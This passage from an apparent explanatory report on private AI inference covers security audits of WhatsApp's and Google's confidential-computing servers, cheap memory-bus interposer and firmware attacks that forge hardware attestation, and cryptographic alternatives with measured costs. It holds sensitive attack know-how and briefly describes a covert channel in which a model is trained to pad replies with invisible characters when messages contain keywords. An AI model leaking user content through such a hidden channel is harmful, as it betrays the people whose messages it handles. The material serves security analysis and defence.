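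One of these findings affects the text of users' requests more directly than its low rating might suggest. When some requests failed, the WhatsApp app on the phone copied the server's reply into its diagnostic logs. Meta engineers with the right permissions could read these logs in plaintext, and Meta kept the data for 30 or 90 days under its logging rules. A failed reply may contain little of the original messages, but the sealed server's protections don't cover a copy that the phone sends to Meta. Meta answered that it relies on code review and on collecting as little data as possible.

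Meta also left the length of replies visible. Hess and colleagues describe how engineers could train a model to add many invisible characters to its reply whenever a message contains certain keywords, then watch the encrypted traffic for unusually long replies. Meta agreed that the risk was low, because a sophisticated attack would reveal very little about unidentified people, and promised to keep working on it.

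Two other findings remain open pending future changes. First, an attacker could record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer. Meta says it is moving to encryption that resists this. Second, Cloudflare's log can be trusted only if Cloudflare is honest. Meta replied that an attacker would need two companies to cooperate, and that later versions will let others check the log mathematically.

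### NCC Group's review of WhatsApp summaries

NCC Group examined the summary feature over the same months, mainly by reading source code. Bakos Lang and colleagues checked the feature against seven promises Meta had written. They confirmed that only the user can start a summary and that the servers don't keep the messages afterwards.

They singled out three flaws, all of which Meta fixed:

- The virtual machine set up network connections that it did not need and that the hypervisor had supplied. Data could have left through them.
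- Phones accepted old versions of the server software indefinitely, including versions with known flaws.
- Meta itself, and not Fastly, distributed the keys for the relay, which would have let it single out one person's requests.

Hess and colleagues reported the last two as well. heise online's *Writing Help* counts 49 vulnerabilities by adding the two reports together, which counts some of them twice. The auditors also disagreed about how much the flaws mattered. NCC Group listed the old software versions among its three most notable findings, while Trail of Bits rated the same problem informational.

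Bakos Lang and colleagues conclude that users still have to trust Meta not to hide malicious behaviour in software it keeps private, not to collude with Cloudflare or Fastly, and to guard the keys it uses to sign software. They add that the protections in AMD's and NVIDIA's chips are fairly new and have an imperfect record.

### Google's relay, and who can approve a server

NCC Group rated none of its findings on Google's system high or critical. Two of the three medium findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's memory, which threatens the service but not anyone's privacy. The third is the timing flaw in the relay.

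Before a phone can send an anonymous request, it has to prove to one of Google's servers that it is a genuine device, and that server can tell which device it is. The request then reaches a different server through the relay, without the phone's network address. An insider who could see the times of both events could try to match them. If only one phone had proved it was genuine just before a request arrived, the request would have to have come from that phone.

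Google called this a theoretical risk, because so many people use the system at once that an insider could not easily tell whose request was whose. The Hacker News reported that Google considered the risk low. NCC Group agreed that the flaw would be hard to exploit, but rated the overall risk medium. It considered timing attacks the most prominent threat to users' privacy in the system, because a lone insider might be able to try one and would probably not be caught.

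Google's argument holds for a single ordinary request but is weaker for someone with unusual habits. In an invented example, 10 million phones use the service and 1,000 of them authenticate in the minute before any given request, so each request has 1,000 possible senders. But if an insider sees two exceptionally large uploads and has reason to think one person sent both, only phones in both groups of 1,000 could be the sender's. Any other phone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in one group and a 1 in 100 million chance of being in both, so the sender's phone would probably be the only match.

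The insider would learn who had sent the uploads and when, but not what they contained. The greater danger is that an attacker who had also broken into a server could use the timing to find a particular victim's requests, which the relay is meant to prevent. Hess and colleagues found a related weakness at Meta, where an engineer could send one region's traffic to a single data centre and then compare times. Meta also replied that such attacks get harder as more people use the service.

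NCC Group concluded more broadly that Google has robustly limited the risk to users unless Google, "as a whole organization", decides to approve an altered server that copies their data. Google's internal procedures should stop any single employee from corrupting Borg Prime, the system that checks and approves its servers.

That is weaker than Yagnik's promise that "not even Google" could access the data. NCC Group thinks the limit is unavoidable, because a company that builds its own chips could always add a hidden way to extract data. This is true of the chips, but Google also chose to use an internal system to determine which software to trust. The public software record it announced in September 2026 should reduce that weakness.

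Pogorelec reports that Google published another audit report with that announcement. The 2025 review can't be used to judge the lasting memory that Google DeepMind presented at the same time, because the servers it describes kept users' data only in working memory and for as short a time as possible.

### How much a paid audit can establish

Outsiders could not have found many of these flaws because they could not, for example, see how Meta built its server software or run Meta's servers with an altered hypervisor. But even auditors have limited access. NCC Group wanted to check that a crashing program at Google would not save a copy of users' data. It did not have permission to look at the relevant systems, so Google shared a screen, crashed three programs and showed that no copy appeared. According to Google's documents, only those three programs handle raw user data, but NCC Group could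 not feasibly verify this. It only lightly reviewed more than 370 internal services that the programs could contact.

The client also decides what the auditors examine. NCC Group's review of Google excluded the AMD-based platform, and most of the serious flaws found in Meta's system were in the corresponding part. Google's 11 findings against Meta's 28 are therefore no evidence that Google's system is safer. Google wrote in its launch brief that an external auditor had validated the design against "strict privacy and security guidelines", but did not mention the exclusion in that passage.

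The client also influences what the public sees. Trail of Bits published its report at Meta's request. NCC Group gave Google private reports and spent 15 of its 100 days preparing and reviewing a public summary. A company could keep a damning report private, so published audits probably make the industry look better than it is. Still, Meta allowed eight high-severity findings to be published, with instructions for exploiting several of them, which suggests that it did not insist on a flattering account. The three audits are also less independent of one another than they look, since five of the eight consultants named on NCC Group's WhatsApp report also worked on its Google report.

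The results also go out of date. Meta's approvals for its basic system image last three weeks, so phones should have stopped accepting the early 2025 images long ago. Both WhatsApp reviews concentrated on message summaries, and Meta has since added Incognito Chat, which supports conversations of many messages. Trail of Bits recommended further reviews as the system developed.

No comparable commissioned audit of Apple's system appears to be public. Apple instead lets outside researchers verify its commitments and pays those who find flaws. This allows many people to inspect every new release. However, Trail of Bits found Meta's unmeasured settings before launch, while Selmanaj found a similar gap in Apple's software after its release.

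### Reproducible builds

An audit would be more useful if outsiders could repeat it. Apple also lacks the reproducible builds this requires, which would let outsiders check that the published source code matches the fingerprint in the transparency log.

Hess and colleagues rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity flaw and gave an example of what it could hide. At the time of the review, Meta's staff compiled the server's startup program by hand and kept it in an internal store. This program checks that the next piece of software has the right 32-byte fingerprint. A dishonest engineer could have changed it to check only the first four bytes. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for an ordinary computer to find a malicious file that matches, while no computer could do this for all 32 bytes.

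The altered program would have behaved normally in every ordinary test. Its fingerprint would have gone into the public log as part of a routine update, and phones would have accepted it. Someone could have found the change only by noticing one shortened comparison in the machine code. The auditors thought it highly unlikely that anyone, including Meta's own security engineers, would ever do so.

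Meta now builds its software automatically and keeps records that tie each program to its source, which makes this attack much harder for one employee. It has also moved to an open-source program for running the model. But outsiders still could not reproduce a whole server image when Trail of Bits completed its report, so the auditors considered the flaw only partly fixed. In April 2025 Meta had promised that independent researchers would be able to continuously verify the system's privacy and security, but judging by the audit, they could not yet do so fully.

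Trail of Bits also recommended steps that Meta could take sooner. It could publish more source code, provide tools for running the server images on rented cloud machines, and commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it, as Apple does with its 90-day limit. Bakos Lang and colleagues likewise called for open-source code and reproducible builds for the whole system. When NCC Group reviewed Google's system, outsiders could verify even less. An auditor needed access to Google's internal systems to check whether the running programs were the approved ones, and it was unclear whether the log covered all the settings those programs relied on.

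Even fully reproducible builds would not let the public check the models, which companies treat as trade secrets. Meta shows its own only to firms that have signed confidentiality agreements. At the time of the audit, Meta stored its models in a file format that can contain program code, so a model file could have included code that leaked messages. Meta has since switched to software that does not load that format.

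## Laboratory attacks on the protected hardware

Trail of Bits left physical attacks out of its review of WhatsApp's servers, and NVIDIA excludes sophisticated ones from the threats its confidential mode is meant to stop. University researchers have used such attacks to break the memory protection of Intel and AMD processors, which Google, Meta and Apple's new Google Cloud servers all rely on. They attacked their own machines in laboratories, so their results show that these attacks are possible but don't show whether anyone has used them on a real service.

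### Why an observer can match values

A server's processor keeps most of its working data on memory modules, which are separate cards plugged into the main circuit board. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the cardiologist's letter before sending it to a module, so a person who taps the wires between them sees only *ciphertext* (encrypted data).

On current servers, however, this encryption is *deterministic*. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the memory address, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the wires both times. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) identifies this as a major cause of the 2025 attacks.

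Suppose a program handles a secret number as a series of digits from 0 to 3, and writes each digit in turn to the same address. With invented values, the observer would see this:

| Digit written | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7F |
| 1 | C2 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | E8 |

The observer doesn't have the left-hand column at first, but can fill it in if the program starts by writing 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order and anyone can learn this by reading its code. When 19, 7F and E8 later cross the wires, the observer knows that the digits are 2, 0 and 3. In base 4, that is 2 × 16 + 0 × 4 + 3, or 35, so the observer has learned the secret without the encryption key.

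In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this method on the Intel program that vouches for a machine's attestation keys. To sign, the program picks a random number, splits it into short pieces and looks up each piece in a table it has just calculated from public values. The researchers matched the ciphertexts to the table's entries and recovered the random number from one signature.

An attacker who learns the random number can calculate the signing key. In a small example of the arithmetic, every result is a remainder after dividing by 101. The signature multiplied by the random number must equal the message's fingerprint plus the product of a published number and the signing key. Say the signature is 95, the fingerprint is 20, the published number is 3 and the random number is the 35 from the earlier example. Then 95 × 35 is 3,325, which leaves 93. Subtracting the fingerprint gives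 73, so three times the signing key must leave 73. The only key below 101 that fits is 58, because 3 × 58 is 174. Without the 35, any key would have been possible. The real numbers have more than 70 digits, but the calculation is just as easy for a computer.

SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older technology for protecting part of a program, originally ran on PCs and avoided this weakness by changing the encryption with every write. That version could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, and Intel dropped it on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing chips through an update.

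### Four devices on the memory wires

In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues tapped the memory wires of an Intel server to see which addresses a protected program used (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*). They estimated that the set-up cost about $170,000, so companies selling protected services could argue that few attackers would spend so much. Chuang and colleagues consider that figure a vast overestimate. Researchers have since done more with much cheaper *interposers*, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot.

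| Attack | Memory | Processors | Cost of the device | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon | Up to $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel's third-generation Xeon, and AMD servers | Under 50 euros | Protected data on both makers' servers |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6, and AMD's Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |
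| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel servers with TDX or SGX, and AMD servers with SEV-SNP | Under $200 | Forged attestations on TDX, and interference with protected virtual machines on both |

DDR5 is the newer type of memory. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, gives the cost range for the two DDR4 devices.

WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory signals. Battering RAM also alters them, making two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker's software has permission to use one address and can use it to reach protected data stored at the other. The Battering RAM team created similar overlaps in 2024 by changing the size a memory module reports, and processor makers responded with software that checks for overlaps as the server starts. Battering RAM's device behaves normally during that check and creates the overlap afterward. According to KU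 Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, maintenance staff or a government with brief access to the circuit board could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap's interception of memory traffic to DDR5. Security writer Bruce Schneier describes it in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) as a three-minute attack that also requires control of the server's operating system, which a cloud host already has. AMD's newest processors can hide a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, which stops a host from matching encrypted values in software. But the ciphertext still crosses the wires between the processor and memory, and Chuang and colleagues used it to recover signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

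*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly. Secure Nested Paging stops a hostile host from restoring an old page of memory in software, but a device on the wires can have the same effect by dropping a write, such as one that turned logging off. On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge its attestation. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that the attacker needs control of the server's software and brief access to the machine.

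Intel (2025) suggests a memory mode with cryptographic integrity checks as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. The checks detect altered data, but they seem unlikely to stop DDRop, which drops writes and so leaves old but unaltered data in memory.

### What a stolen attestation key allows

An attacker who attaches a device to read a server's memory gets the data that passes through that server while the device is in place. If they also extract the attestation key, they can keep stealing data after removing the device.

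In the simple version of attestation, the chip signs the statement "measurement 9c41, public key P". An attacker with the stolen key can sign the same statement, with their own public key in place of P, on an ordinary computer that has no protected hardware and runs any software they choose. The measurement is on the public list and the signature leads back to Intel, so the phone encrypts the letter to the attacker. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date, so a rule that accepts only fully updated machines would not have rejected it.

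The forgery also got past NVIDIA's check. NVIDIA's attestation shows that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode, but the user depends on the confidential virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work. Chuang and colleagues forged the virtual machine's attestation and presented a real NVIDIA attestation from a different computer. They tested this on two applications, including a front end for a language model, built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for confidential computing. Both passed the check while running with no protection.

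### Attacks that need only software

A cloud host can also try attacks from its own software, without opening the server. Intel and AMD say their products prevent this kind of attack, but researchers published several against AMD in 2026.

Three of the attacks, from ETH Zurich, exploit Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. When a server starts, a small security processor inside the chip sets up the table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) changed the routes on the network so that the security processor wrongly treated the set-up as complete. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) made the security processor write values chosen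 by the attacker. XCA's *Mior* (2026) sent the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control, so that its checks passed while the real table remained empty.

Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the machine. An outside intruder would struggle to get both, but the cloud host has them. According to The Hacker News, AMD's firmware fix for Mior is dated August 12, and further firmware for server makers is planned for December.

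Other attacks exploit the way processors work ahead to save time. *SKYFALL* recovers data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache, which holds recently used data. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed that a host can corrupt a virtual machine's record of where it is in a program, and so run the host's own code inside the machine. The attack depends on a common setting that lets two tasks share one processor core. AMD has issued updates for both attacks.

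Updates protect users only if phones can tell which servers have them. WhatsApp can check a server's patch level because AMD's chips use a different signing key for each level. Each chip holds a secret number, which its security processor puts through a hash function repeatedly to make the signing key. Firmware with a lower patch level gets a secret that has been hashed more times. In a simplified version, firmware at level 8 gets the secret after 247 rounds and firmware at level 3 gets it after 252. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so an attacker who breaks level 3 can't work out the key for level 8.

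Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke the separation on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with SEV-SNP. They loaded old firmware with a flaw AMD had disclosed in 2021, which gave them control of the security processor. The firmware cannot read the fuses that store the secret number, but a mistake lets it write to them. They worked out the whole number by writing to one fuse at a time and checking whether the chip's signing key changed. They could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD has not released.

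AMD's internal expert saw no need for action because the attack starts from a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. This reasoning is weak because AMD designed the patch levels to contain old vulnerabilities and cannot change the faulty startup code in chips it has already sold. AMD's later generations add a check that blocks the attack's first step. A service that uses AMD processors can protect its users by refusing Milan chips, whatever patch level they report.

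### The dispute over physical access

The hardware makers do not deny that the memory attacks work. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel points to its 2021 paper, which said that this type of memory encryption gives limited protection against someone with physical access. Intel does not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position for DDR5.

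Schneier answers that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Chuang and colleagues point out that Intel and AMD designed these chips for data centres and rely on the operator to guard the building, while many companies use them so that customers need not trust the operator. They advise that "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud."

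The makers are right that their technical papers exclude these physical attacks, and a customer's engineers could have found the exclusion. But NVIDIA has told the public that not even a system's builders can look at the data. Its exclusion of "sophisticated" physical attacks was also easier to defend when the published estimate for tapping the memory wires was $170,000; a device that does it now costs $200. A confidential virtual machine still keeps out an administrator who logs in remotely, or an intruder with that administrator's password, but not a host willing to send someone to attach a circuit board to the server.

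None of the researchers or manufacturers reports an attack of this kind on a real service. Flashbots, whose BuilderNet system for the Ethereum blockchain was one of TEE.fail's test cases, says that the attacks have not compromised any production system. This is only modest reassurance, because an attack that leaves no trace could go unreported. The break-in at Phala is better evidence, because the intruder got in through a monitoring dashboard even though the laboratory attack on Phala's toolkit had been public for months. As long as providers make mistakes like that, few criminals will bother to attack memory modules. A state that can compel a host to cooperate has more reason to use these attacks.

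### Lists of authorised machines

The defences Apple, Google and Meta describe work at different points in an attack. The attacker has to reach a server, extract its secrets, pass off a fake machine as genuine and then get a victim's request sent to the fake machine.

Lists of authorised machines guard against fake ones. Every processor has a permanent identity, and the manufacturer's certificate ties that identity to the chip's signing key. Someone who extracted the key from a privately bought processor could forge a report with a valid signature, but the certificate would identify a chip that is not on the list. Apple's hardware ledger and Meta's published machine identities both work this way. The phone has to take the identity from the certificate, because a thief with the signing key can write anything in the report.

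Companies disagree about who should make the list. AMD gives registered cloud companies a signing key that identifies their machines, and Intel lets a machine's owner sign a statement of ownership. Each scheme covers only its maker's chips. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Flashbots wants to build on, keeps a shared registry of chips and their locations. Members may have to see a machine in person before adding it, and a majority must approve it. Sakurai proposes letting any organisation sign the identities of its own machines. In his tests, this added about five milliseconds to each check and worked with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, though he could test Arm's only in emulation. He works for Acompany, which develops the tool.

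A list of machines does not protect against an interposer installed in one of the listed machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own servers, and makes the organisation responsible for guarding them. For WhatsApp, that organisation is Meta, so users again have to trust the company whose access the hardware was supposed to prevent.

The same limit applies to a flaw that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found in how attestation combines with encrypted connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can redirect a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised machine without the user's device noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. SC Media names Meta's Private Processing among the affected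 systems. Sakurai argues that a list would remove most of the danger, because the attacker could redirect the connection only to another machine that the organisation guards.

### Seals, second signatures and random routing

Sealing the hardware makes it harder to fit a device in the first place. Apple photographs and seals its own servers and has them checked on arrival. Its chips have another advantage, since Macs with Apple processors carry their memory in the same package as the processor and have no slot for an interposer. This is a reason to expect the known devices to fail, but none of the teams tested Apple's chips, and a determined attack might still succeed. Neither protection automatically extends to Google's buildings, where Apple's service runs on Intel processors. An inspection on arrival also would not stop a technician from opening the server a month later and installing DDRop's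 device, which takes minutes.

Apple requires two independent roots of trust on Google Cloud, so TEE.fail's forged Intel statement would not be enough by itself. The attacker would also need a valid statement from the second root, and might try to borrow one, as TEE.fail did with a genuine NVIDIA signature from another machine. A second signature therefore helps only if something reliable ties it to the same server as the first. It also wouldn't stop DDRop or a wiretap on a genuine server, because that server would pass both checks.

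Even if every other defense fails, relays and random routing stop an attacker from choosing whose requests reach the machines they control. This protection weakens as the attacker controls more machines, and one stolen key could sign for any number of fake servers, each of which would receive a share of the traffic. A list of machines prevents this if the service also detects when the same chip identity appears in more than one place.

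## Cryptographic alternatives and the measured cost of each approach

The designs described so far depend on a sealed chip, which someone with a cheap device and a few minutes at the server may be able to defeat. Cryptographic methods don't need the chip. A server can compute on a prompt that stays encrypted, or several companies can each hold a fragment of the prompt that is meaningless by itself. Users can also avoid the server by running a smaller model on their own device. All of these approaches either run more slowly or limit the size of the model.

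### Homomorphic encryption

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. In a toy version that is far too weak for real use, a phone hides single digits with the secret key 1,009.

1. To encrypt 3, the phone picks a small number ending in 3, say 23, and adds a multiple of 1,009, say 7,063. It sends 7,086. In the same way, it turns 4 into 14 and then into 5,059.
2. The server adds the two numbers it received and returns 12,145.
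3. The phone divides by 1,009, gets a remainder of 37 and keeps the last digit, 7, which is 3 + 4.

Multiplication works too. The product of 7,086 and 5,059 is 35,848,074, which leaves a remainder of 322. The last digit of 322 is 2, the same as the last digit of 3 × 4. A language model consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a server could in principle run one this way.

The padding grows with each multiplication. The phone padded its digits to 23 and 14, and one multiplication took the padding to 322. If the server multiplies by 7,086 again, the padding reaches 7,406. This exceeds the key, so the phone decrypts a 3 when the answer should end in 6. Real schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications before the server must refresh the data with a step called *bootstrapping*. According to *FESC* (2026), this step is slow and adds small errors.

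A model also needs exponentials and divisions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who released open-source software for running Meta's Llama 3 on encrypted prompts, replaced these with polynomials. Polynomials need only addition and multiplication, but they are accurate only over a certain range of inputs. The team chose the ranges from sample text and added safety margins and checks in case an unusual prompt fell outside them.

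In their system, the phone keeps the secret key and sends the server the encrypted prompt, along with *evaluation keys* that allow calculation but not decryption. The server should not be able to work out the prompt from anything it sees, as long as *ring learning with errors*, a mathematical problem, is hard to solve. It can still see the prompt's length. The guarantee also assumes that the server follows the agreed procedure, so a user could not rely on it to detect whether the provider had quietly run a cheaper model.

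Ring learning with errors is a problem about structured lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has proved that the problem is hard to solve, so better attacks could weaken the guarantee and might let anyone who had stored an encrypted prompt read it. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two cryptographic standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, that rest on related problems. Homomorphic encryption uses structured lattices with very different settings, so their approval doesn't establish whether it is safe.

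### Secure multi-party computation

*Secure multi-party computation* (MPC) divides the data among parties who each compute on their own part. Suppose a phone user wants two companies to add 37 and 25 without either company learning either number. The phone and the companies keep only the last two digits of any result. The phone splits each number into two shares, choosing the first at random and the second so that the two shares add up to the number.

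| | Company A | Company B | Shares combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 37 | 81 | 56 | 137, so 37 |
| Shares of 25 | 64 | 61 | 125, so 25 |
| Each company adds its own shares | 145, so 45 | 117, so 17 | 62 |

Company A would have been just as likely to receive 81 if the secret had been 5 or 90, so no amount of computing power would help it find the secret. But if the two companies combine their shares, they learn the secret immediately.

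Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. The product (81 + 56) × (64 + 61) includes 81 × 61, but only A knows 81 and only B knows 61. To calculate it, the companies have to exchange messages masked with random numbers prepared in advance. Some steps in a language model take several rounds of messages, so the network can slow the calculation more than the processors do.

The choice of parties greatly affects what the user has to trust. In a two-party system, the user's own device can be one of the parties, so no two companies could collude, but the device must take part throughout. Three-party systems are often faster but rely on outside companies to keep their shares apart. A court with authority over all of those companies could presumably order each to save and hand over its share.

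*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use MPC, homomorphic encryption or related methods. Of these, 49 hide the provider's model from the user as well as the prompt from the provider. But 55 assume that every party follows the protocol, though it may try to learn from what it sees, and only four defend against a party that breaks the protocol. Users also can't adopt these methods on their own, because the provider has to run the protocol (*From Models to Services*, 2026).

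### Masked work on an ordinary GPU

Hybrid designs use a small sealed machine but run most of the arithmetic on an unprotected GPU. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such design, Talaria, developed at Peking University and Tencent. The user's prompt goes to a confidential virtual machine that the user has checked by attestation. This machine handles the steps that don't need the model's weights (its parameters), and the provider's GPU does the multiplications that do. The virtual machine adds a random mask to everything it sends to the GPU.

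Suppose the weights turn any pair of numbers (a, b) into (2a, a + 3b), and the virtual machine needs the result for the private pair (3, 4).

1. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the GPU a public pair, (1, 2), and gets back (2, 7).
2. For this token, it picks a secret number, 10. Ten times the public pair gives a mask of (10, 20), so it sends the GPU (13, 24).
3. The GPU returns (26, 85).
4. The virtual machine subtracts ten times (2, 7) and is left with (6, 15), the correct result for (3, 4).

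The virtual machine never receives the weights, and the GPU never receives the unmasked numbers (3, 4). On a collection of patient notes, an existing attack recovered 98.6% of the prompts' tokens from the unmasked numbers and 1.5% from the masked ones. Masking did not change the model's answers.

The design seems to have a serious gap, though. The GPU has the public pair, which shows that the second number in any mask is twice the first. It can therefore cancel the mask by doubling the 13 and subtracting the 24. This gives 2, the same result as the private pair would give (2 × 3 − 4 = 2).

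Real masks combine many public lists of numbers, but the protocol must use fewer lists than there are numbers in each one, or the virtual machine could work out the weights. As a result, some combination of the private numbers always gets through unmasked. The provider could calculate the same combination for every token in the model's vocabulary and look for a match. Huang and colleagues warn in their appendix that masks with this kind of known structure leak exact information. They say that masks must cover the whole space, but the masks in their main protocol do not. None of the three attacks they tested was designed to exploit this leak, so the low recovery rates don't rule out an attack that does.

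Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, found a similar leak in an earlier masking system. Their own system builds each mask from a few randomly chosen columns of a large public table, and its secrecy depends on the standard assumption that nobody can tell such a mix from random numbers. It also checks the untrusted GPU's results, so it would catch a provider that cheated. But it works with models whose weights are public, and the trusted side and the untrusted GPU exchange messages for each multiplication, so they need a very fast link. In practice, the trusted side would probably be a sealed GPU in the same data centre. Such hybrids reduce the amount of sealed hardware a provider needs, but the user still has to trust some of it.

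### Models on the user's own device

If the model runs on the user's laptop, the prompt does not have to leave the laptop. If it stays there, no provider holds a copy that it could leak or a court could demand. The user still has to trust the laptop and the app, and an agent that searches the web from home reveals a good deal through the sites it visits.

Memory is the main constraint on running a model on a laptop. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter needs about 4 gigabytes, which most laptops can spare. Merbaum and colleagues tried a 32-billion-parameter model at about one byte per parameter on a laptop with 30 gigabytes of memory and no separate graphics chip. The model did not fit in memory, and a 128-token reply took close to an hour. The laptop could not run the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 at all. Maverick let the laptop use Llama 4 at 7 to 15 tokens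 per second, but only in a mode that checks the server's work and lets the server read the prompt.

Merbaum and colleagues note that by July 2026 the open model Kimi K3 outperformed Claude models at designing web interfaces, but the hardware to run it costs an estimated $550,000 to $1 million. The models that fit on a laptop are much smaller, and there is less direct evidence of how their answers compare. In the tests described earlier, Apple's software proofread text on the device but sent summaries to the cloud. Apple pays for that cloud service and gives it away, so it has a reason to keep on the device any task the small model does well enough. It apparently didn't think summaries met that standard. This is only Apple's judgement of its own model, and it doesn't show how much worse a local summary of the cardiologist's letter would be.

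### The costs side by side

The newest figures for homomorphic encryption come from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The table's figures for NEXUS, another homomorphic system, and for three systems that use MPC come from the review by Das and colleagues.

| Approach | Parameters | Hardware | Time | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential GPU with standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | 8 billion | One NVIDIA B200 | 8.3 milliseconds per token, against 5.5 without protection | The request and the reply |
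| Masked work on an ordinary GPU (Merbaum and colleagues) | 72 billion | NVIDIA H200s, one of them unprotected | 19–27 milliseconds per token on the trusted side, not counting the preparation of masks | Masked numbers for each round of multiplications |
| Homomorphic encryption (You and colleagues) | 8 billion | One NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000, or eight | 85 seconds, or 22 with eight, to read a 128-token prompt | One encrypted message each way, plus evaluation keys |
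| Homomorphic encryption (NEXUS) | 8 billion | Four NVIDIA A100s | About 28 minutes per token, or 52 seconds each when 32 requests share the work | One encrypted message each way, plus evaluation keys |
| MPC with three parties (PUMA) | 7 billion | Servers on a 20-gigabit network | 164 seconds per token | 2.1 gigabytes per token |
| MPC with two parties and a dealer (SIGMA) | 7–13 billion | GPUs | 23–38 seconds per token | 12–19 gigabytes per token, plus 255–419 gigabytes of keys per query |
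| MPC and homomorphic encryption combined (BumbleBee) | 7 billion | Ordinary processors | 832 seconds per token | 5.6 gigabytes per token |
| Model on the user's laptop (Merbaum and colleagues) | 32 billion | Eight-core processor, no separate graphics chip | Close to an hour for 128 tokens | None |

The dealer in SIGMA is an extra party that prepares one-time keys before the calculation starts. The times in the table do not include that preparation. At the speeds listed, a 250-token summary of the cardiologist's letter would take about two seconds on the confidential GPU, more than 11 hours with PUMA and more than two days with BumbleBee.

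Homomorphic encryption is improving quickly. In September 2026, Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100. In November, You and colleagues did it in 94.5 seconds on the same type of chip, although with a different method and parameters. Neither time includes generating a reply, which takes further computation for every token. *MOAI* (2026) gives timings for processing a single token that add up to about 24 seconds for each layer of the same model, or about 13 minutes for all 32. Multiplying by the model's weights takes three quarters of that time.

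The MPC figures are rough. *From Models to Services* puts PUMA at about five minutes per token, nearly twice the time in the table, probably because the table's figure is for the second token and leaves out reading the prompt. For BumbleBee, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) gives about eight minutes, while Das and colleagues give almost 14. Das and colleagues compared all 1,891 pairs among their 62 systems and found only one whose published results could be compared directly. None of the headline speed-ups came from better cryptography alone, because each system also changed something else, such as the model, the hardware or which costs it counted.

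The largest model in the review that ran under full conventional protection has 13 billion parameters, a record unbroken since 2024, while ordinary cloud models have passed a trillion. The review projects that a 70-billion-parameter model would take between two minutes and several hours per token, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than running it unprotected. Faster chips would not solve this for MPC, because the parties would have to exchange an estimated 18 to 58 gigabytes per token, which alone would take 24 to 77 minutes on a 100-megabit connection.

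### Why estimates for confidential GPUs differ

Confidential GPUs are commonly said to be under 7% slower. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported that figure in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* for most typical requests on Hopper chips, and found almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. Several of them worked at Phala, which has a commercial interest in a low figure. *Confidential LLM Inference* found a similar slowdown of 4% to 8% on the H100, and a throughput loss of under 10% for a model running on a protected Intel processor without a GPU.

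Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla measured a larger loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). They ran two models on one H100 in Google's cloud. Throughput fell 15% for a model with 7 billion parameters, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and 17% for one with 30 billion, from 994 to 820. (They report 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed.) Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token. The larger model lost more, whereas Zhu and colleagues found the opposite.

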